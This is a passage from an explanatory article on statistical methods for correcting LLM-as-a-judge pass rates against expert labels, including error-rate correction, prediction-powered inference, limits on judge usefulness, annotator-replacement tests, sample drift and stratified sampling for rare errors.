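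But dividing by 0.167 multiplies any error in the observed rate by six. If the judge had passed 94% of the answers, the corrected rate would have been 84%, and at 96% it would have been 96%. The denominator, Youden's J, is the difference between the rates at which the judge passes good and faulty answers, so it is zero when the judge passes both equally often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case because such verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

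The error rates are also uncertain in practice, because they come from the expert sample. A random 200 answers would include only about 20 faulty ones for estimating specificity. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n judged answers, θ is the true rate, and s and c are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The expert sample contains m₁ good answers and m₀ faulty ones. For the example judge, the standard error is about 0.09, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 100%. The 200 expert verdicts alone have a standard error of 0.021 and an interval of 86% to 94%, so the hospital would get a much more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

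The formula works well with a better judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled for comparison, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. Those figures give a J of 0.84, so the formula multiplies errors in the observed rate by only 1.2.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when this correction is more precise than a plain average of the same expert labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge can grade unlimited answers, and the true pass rate is 50%, their condition requires the judge to be right on at least 85% of good answers and 85% of faulty ones. At a true pass rate of 90%, both minimums rise to 93%. None of the seven judges they tested against Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini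 met it on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Adding the difference between expert and judge

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It estimates the judge's average error directly. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the formula is

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert − judge) on the labelled set

For every 100 answers in the example, the difference is +1 for the three good answers that the judge failed and −1 for the eight faulty ones it passed. The average difference over all 100 is −0.05, so the estimate is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. This formula doesn't divide by a small number, which would magnify errors.

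If N is the number of answers in the large set and n the number in the labelled set, the variance is

V(judge)/N + V(expert − judge)/n

With 10,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the variance is 0.0475/10,000 + 0.1075/200, which gives a standard error of about 0.023. That is slightly worse than the 0.021 from the expert verdicts alone, because the differences between expert and judge have a higher variance (0.1075) than the expert verdicts (0.09).

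*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, w:

estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the previous formula and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. To see why the adjustment helps, suppose that the judge passes 98% of the labelled answers but only 95% of the large set. The labelled answers are then probably a little better than usual, and the formula lowers the experts' average accordingly. How far it should go depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. The best weight is

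w = covariance of judge and expert / ((1 + n/N) × V(judge))

For the example judge this is about 0.31. The variance is about 5% lower than with expert grades alone, and the standard error drops from 0.0212 to 0.0207. The hospital could have achieved the same improvement by having clinicians grade 11 more answers.

### Why 89% agreement adds so little

The example judge agrees with the experts on 89% of answers, but its verdicts correlate with theirs at only 0.23. The high pass rates alone would produce most of that agreement, as the judge's low kappa already showed.

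With a very large judged set, the best weighting reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, which is 0.053 here. The standard errors below compare this judge with a sharper one that catches nine of the ten faulty answers and wrongly fails one of the 90 good ones. They are in percentage points, for 200 expert labels and 10,000 judged answers.

| | Example judge | Sharper judge |
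|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Correlation with experts | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Standard error, experts alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Standard error, error-rate correction | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard error, PPI with a weight of 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Standard error, PPI with the best weight | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge | 211 | 887 |

The more accurate judge makes 200 expert labels as informative as nearly 900. Its agreement with experts is only nine points higher than the example judge's, but most of that gain is on faulty answers, which the example judge almost always misjudges.

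Even a judge with the correct overall pass rate can be useless. If it failed a random tenth of the answers, it would match the experts' 90% pass rate on average and agree with them on 82% of answers, but its verdicts would have zero correlation with theirs. The hospital couldn't know that the judge's pass rate was right without checking it against expert labels, and that check would require as many labels as estimating the pass rate from expert labels alone.

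### A limit for judges no better than the system

Dorner and colleagues asked what is the most that any correction method could gain from a judge. They assume that verdicts are pass or fail, that experts label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the answers. The judge may grade any number of further answers.

Their first result is that no such method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. If r is the correlation between judge and expert, the judge therefore multiplies the effective number of expert labels by at most

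1 / (1 − r²)

Their main theorem is that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of expert labels, however many answers it grades.

The example judge meets the condition, since its agreement is 0.89 and the true pass rate is 0.90. A rubber stamp's agreement equals the true pass rate, so the theorem covers judges that agree with experts no more often than a rubber stamp. Such a judge can still be helpful. One that caught all ten faulty answers but also failed ten good ones would have an agreement of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.67, and would multiply the effective number of expert labels by 1.8. The theorem limits this multiplier to two, and the example judge's is only 1.06.

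This matters most when an evaluator tests a new model with a judge of about the same strength. If judging an answer is as hard as writing one, the judge will probably make at least as many mistakes as the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades raises the limit to four. But once developers release a system as strong as that judge, the limit for the new system returns to two, so better models don't remove the problem at the frontier.

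Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It stayed below two in most cases where the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it graded. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts always raised the gain, but never above two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. They add that earlier studies of PPI rarely found gains above 50%.

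The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it can be when the judge has a good reference answer or a rubric written for the question. Experts' time may therefore be better spent writing reference answers than providing more labels for a judge that works without them, though that also depends on how often the hospital will reuse the questions.

### The alternative annotator test

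Some evaluators want to know whether a judge can take an expert's place on a panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. For pass-or-fail labels, it works as follows:

1. At least three experts and the judge label the same random sample of 50 to 100 answers.
2. The researchers set one expert aside. For each answer, they calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the absent expert.
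3. The judge gets a point if its share is at least as high as the absent expert's, and the expert gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get one. Averaging the points gives F for the judge and H for the expert.
4. A paired t-test checks whether F is significantly greater than H − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. The researchers repeat this with each expert set aside, and adjust the results for having run several related tests.
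6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose two cardiologists and the automated judge pass an answer, but a third cardiologist, whose score has been set aside, fails it. The judge agrees with both remaining cardiologists and the third agrees with neither, so only the judge gets a point. For graded scores, the researchers instead compare how far the judge's score and the set-aside expert's score are from the remaining experts' scores.

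Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets labeled by crowd workers, trained annotators or experts. At least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the ten datasets. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had many chances to pass on each one.

The test has a more serious weakness when faults are rare. If three experts agree on all 100 answers in the example and the researchers set ε at 0.2, a rubber stamp ties with every expert on the 90 good answers and loses on the ten faulty ones, so F is 0.90 and H is 1. The gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.03, so it is significantly below 0.2. The rubber stamp therefore beats all three experts and passes the test without catching any faults, and the example judge also passes.

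With ε at 0.1, both would fail. Calderon and colleagues also propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which a hospital should use if most of its answers are good. Passing either version shows only that the judge compares well with one expert, and noisy experts make the test easier to pass. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) repeats a warning that the test becomes unreliable when human agreement is low.

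### When different experts label different answers

The same experts often can't label every answer. A hospital might collect three verdicts on each of 100 answers from whichever of 20 clinicians are free. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. Of the 20 datasets in the study, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

Their procedure draws a random sample of the answers, with repeats allowed, and takes three or more expert labels for each. It measures the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per answer with the judge's and measures the agreement again. It repeats this many times, and the judge passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

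The margin depends on how much the experts disagree. By default, a judge may increase disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, by at most 10%. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, replacing a label may lower it to 0.56. (The margin is smaller for larger panels, where replacing one label has less effect.)

A scorer that approves every answer passed the earlier test but fails this one. When the experts are unanimous, alpha is 1 and the margin is zero. Replacing one of three experts with this scorer would reduce alpha, which is corrected for chance, to about 0.47.

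Omar and colleagues proved that, as the number of answers grows, the probability of accepting a judge that should fail is at most 5%, and the probability of accepting one that should pass approaches 100%. In simulations, where they knew the correct labels, about 100 answers were often enough. When every expert had labelled every answer, the new test accepted more good judges than the earlier tests at any given rate of accepting bad ones. Its acceptance rates stayed the same when different experts labelled different answers.

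They then applied it to 201 combinations of judge and real data, covering text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 cases (35%) with a standard step-by-step prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each case. The second figure probably overstates how well the judges do, since trying five prompting techniques gives a borderline judge several chances to pass. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a hospital can't rely on the same model having passed on a different task.

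The test still needs at least three labels per answer, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only when the experts' agreement is at least 0.2. HealthBench would mostly be unsuitable, because nearly all of its cases have only two labels. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a company with even less data, as few as 25 expert-labelled samples per model, and proposes a method for checking judges with so few. At the fault rate in the example, 25 answers would contain two or three faulty ones, which is too few for any method to show much about which faults the judge misses.

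### When the expert sample is out of date

Collecting expert labels once and reusing the correction every month saves money, but the correction can be wrong when new answers no longer match the old sample. The table shows how three kinds of change would affect the example judge's scores. It ignores sampling error, so every error shown comes from this mismatch.

| What changed | True pass rate | Judge's raw rate | Error-rate correction | PPI with a weight of 1 |
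|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Harder questions, so half the answers are faulty | 50% | 88% | 50% | 83% |
| New system, whose faults the judge catches half as often | 90% | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| New guideline, which makes 5 of every 90 good answers wrong | 85% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

The error-rate correction still works on the harder questions because the judge still passes 96.7% of good answers and catches 20% of faulty ones. PPI assumes that the average difference between expert and judge scores is still −0.05, but it is now −0.38 because there are more faulty answers for the judge to miss. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations, which is partly why they recommend the error-rate correction.

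Their argument holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is often unrealistic. Harder questions may produce subtler mistakes, and a new system may write so fluently that the judge misses more mistakes. In the third row of changes, the new system is no better than the old one. The judge's raw scores differ by only one point, but the corrected scores put the new system six points ahead.

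Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much J can vary between systems. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions in mathematics and biology, and two judges graded the answers.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma's answers | J for Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
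| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the systems were small enough to be chance in mathematics but not in biology, where applying one system's error rates to both produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. A weak judge's error rates are hard to estimate, and errors in the assumed rates also have a larger effect, because that effect is proportional to 1/J.

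Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could plausibly be zero. However, a small sample may miss a real difference, and the check requires expert labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from reusing a correction. When comparing products, it is usually safer to label a fresh random sample of each product's answers and use weighted PPI, which did well in Fiedler's simulations across the full range of judge quality.

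A new guideline makes the old expert verdicts on affected answers wrong. The judge's scores don't change, so neither formula can reveal the error. Experts have to regrade those answers in the sample, and the judge's references or rubrics may need updating too. Replacing the judge model or rewording its prompt also invalidates the old error rates, but this is easier to fix because the new judge can grade the answers that experts have already labelled.

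### Sampling rare dangerous errors

A random sample is inefficient for studying rare faults. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had this problem when testing a system that checked whether citations were real. The system's 96% accuracy did not show that it did better than calling every citation real. The researchers therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations from four groups, chosen to include more fabrications, and labelled them without seeing the system's evidence.

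When the LLM judge overruled an earlier automatic check and labelled a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. The judge never examined citations that the automatic check had already labelled real, and of 20 such citations, only 12 were labelled correctly. A sample drawn only from citations the judge had reviewed would have missed the system's least accurate labels.

The same approach would help the hospital find more faulty answers. Of the 10,000 answers, the example judge fails 500, including 200 faulty ones, and passes 9,500, including 800 faulty ones. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 20 faulty ones. If clinicians instead label 100 answers that the judge failed and 100 that it passed, they will find about 40 faulty answers in the first group and about eight in the second.

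The judge now appears to have caught 40 of 48 faulty answers, or 83%, when its true recall is 20%. To correct this, the hospital has to weight each answer by the number of answers it represents. Each answer from the first group represents five, and each from the second represents 95, which brings the estimated recall back to about 20%. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of images, needed the same correction because it had chosen its sample by its judge's scores. Without the correction, the estimate of the judge's bias in one experimental condition would have been off by more than 0.38 points.

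These weights work only if the hospital sets and records each answer's chance of selection in advance. If clinicians choose what to read next based on what they have just found, the usual formulas no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods for evaluating AI assume a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a method for ranking models when the choice of comparisons depends on earlier results.

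Very rare errors remain difficult to measure even with a good screen. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them 37% of the time. A more sensitive automated judge flags 1,000 answers, including 45 of the dangerous ones. If clinicians read 150 flagged answers and 50 unflagged ones, they will find about seven dangerous answers in the first group and probably none in the second.

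Finding no dangerous answers among those 50 would give little reassurance, because up to 6% of the 9,000 unflagged answers, or more than 500, could still be dangerous. Finding one would be just as hard to interpret, because it would represent 180 answers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged answer in 1,000 is dangerous, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no dangerous ones.

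Few hospitals can afford that, so they need other ways to find wrong answers that the judge missed. They could compare every dose with a drug database, or have a second judge look for one specific fault, and sample more heavily from the answers these checks flag. They could also plant wrong doses in 100 good answers and count how many the judge catches. That would measure recall for planted errors cheaply, but the result belongs in the correction formula only if real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones.
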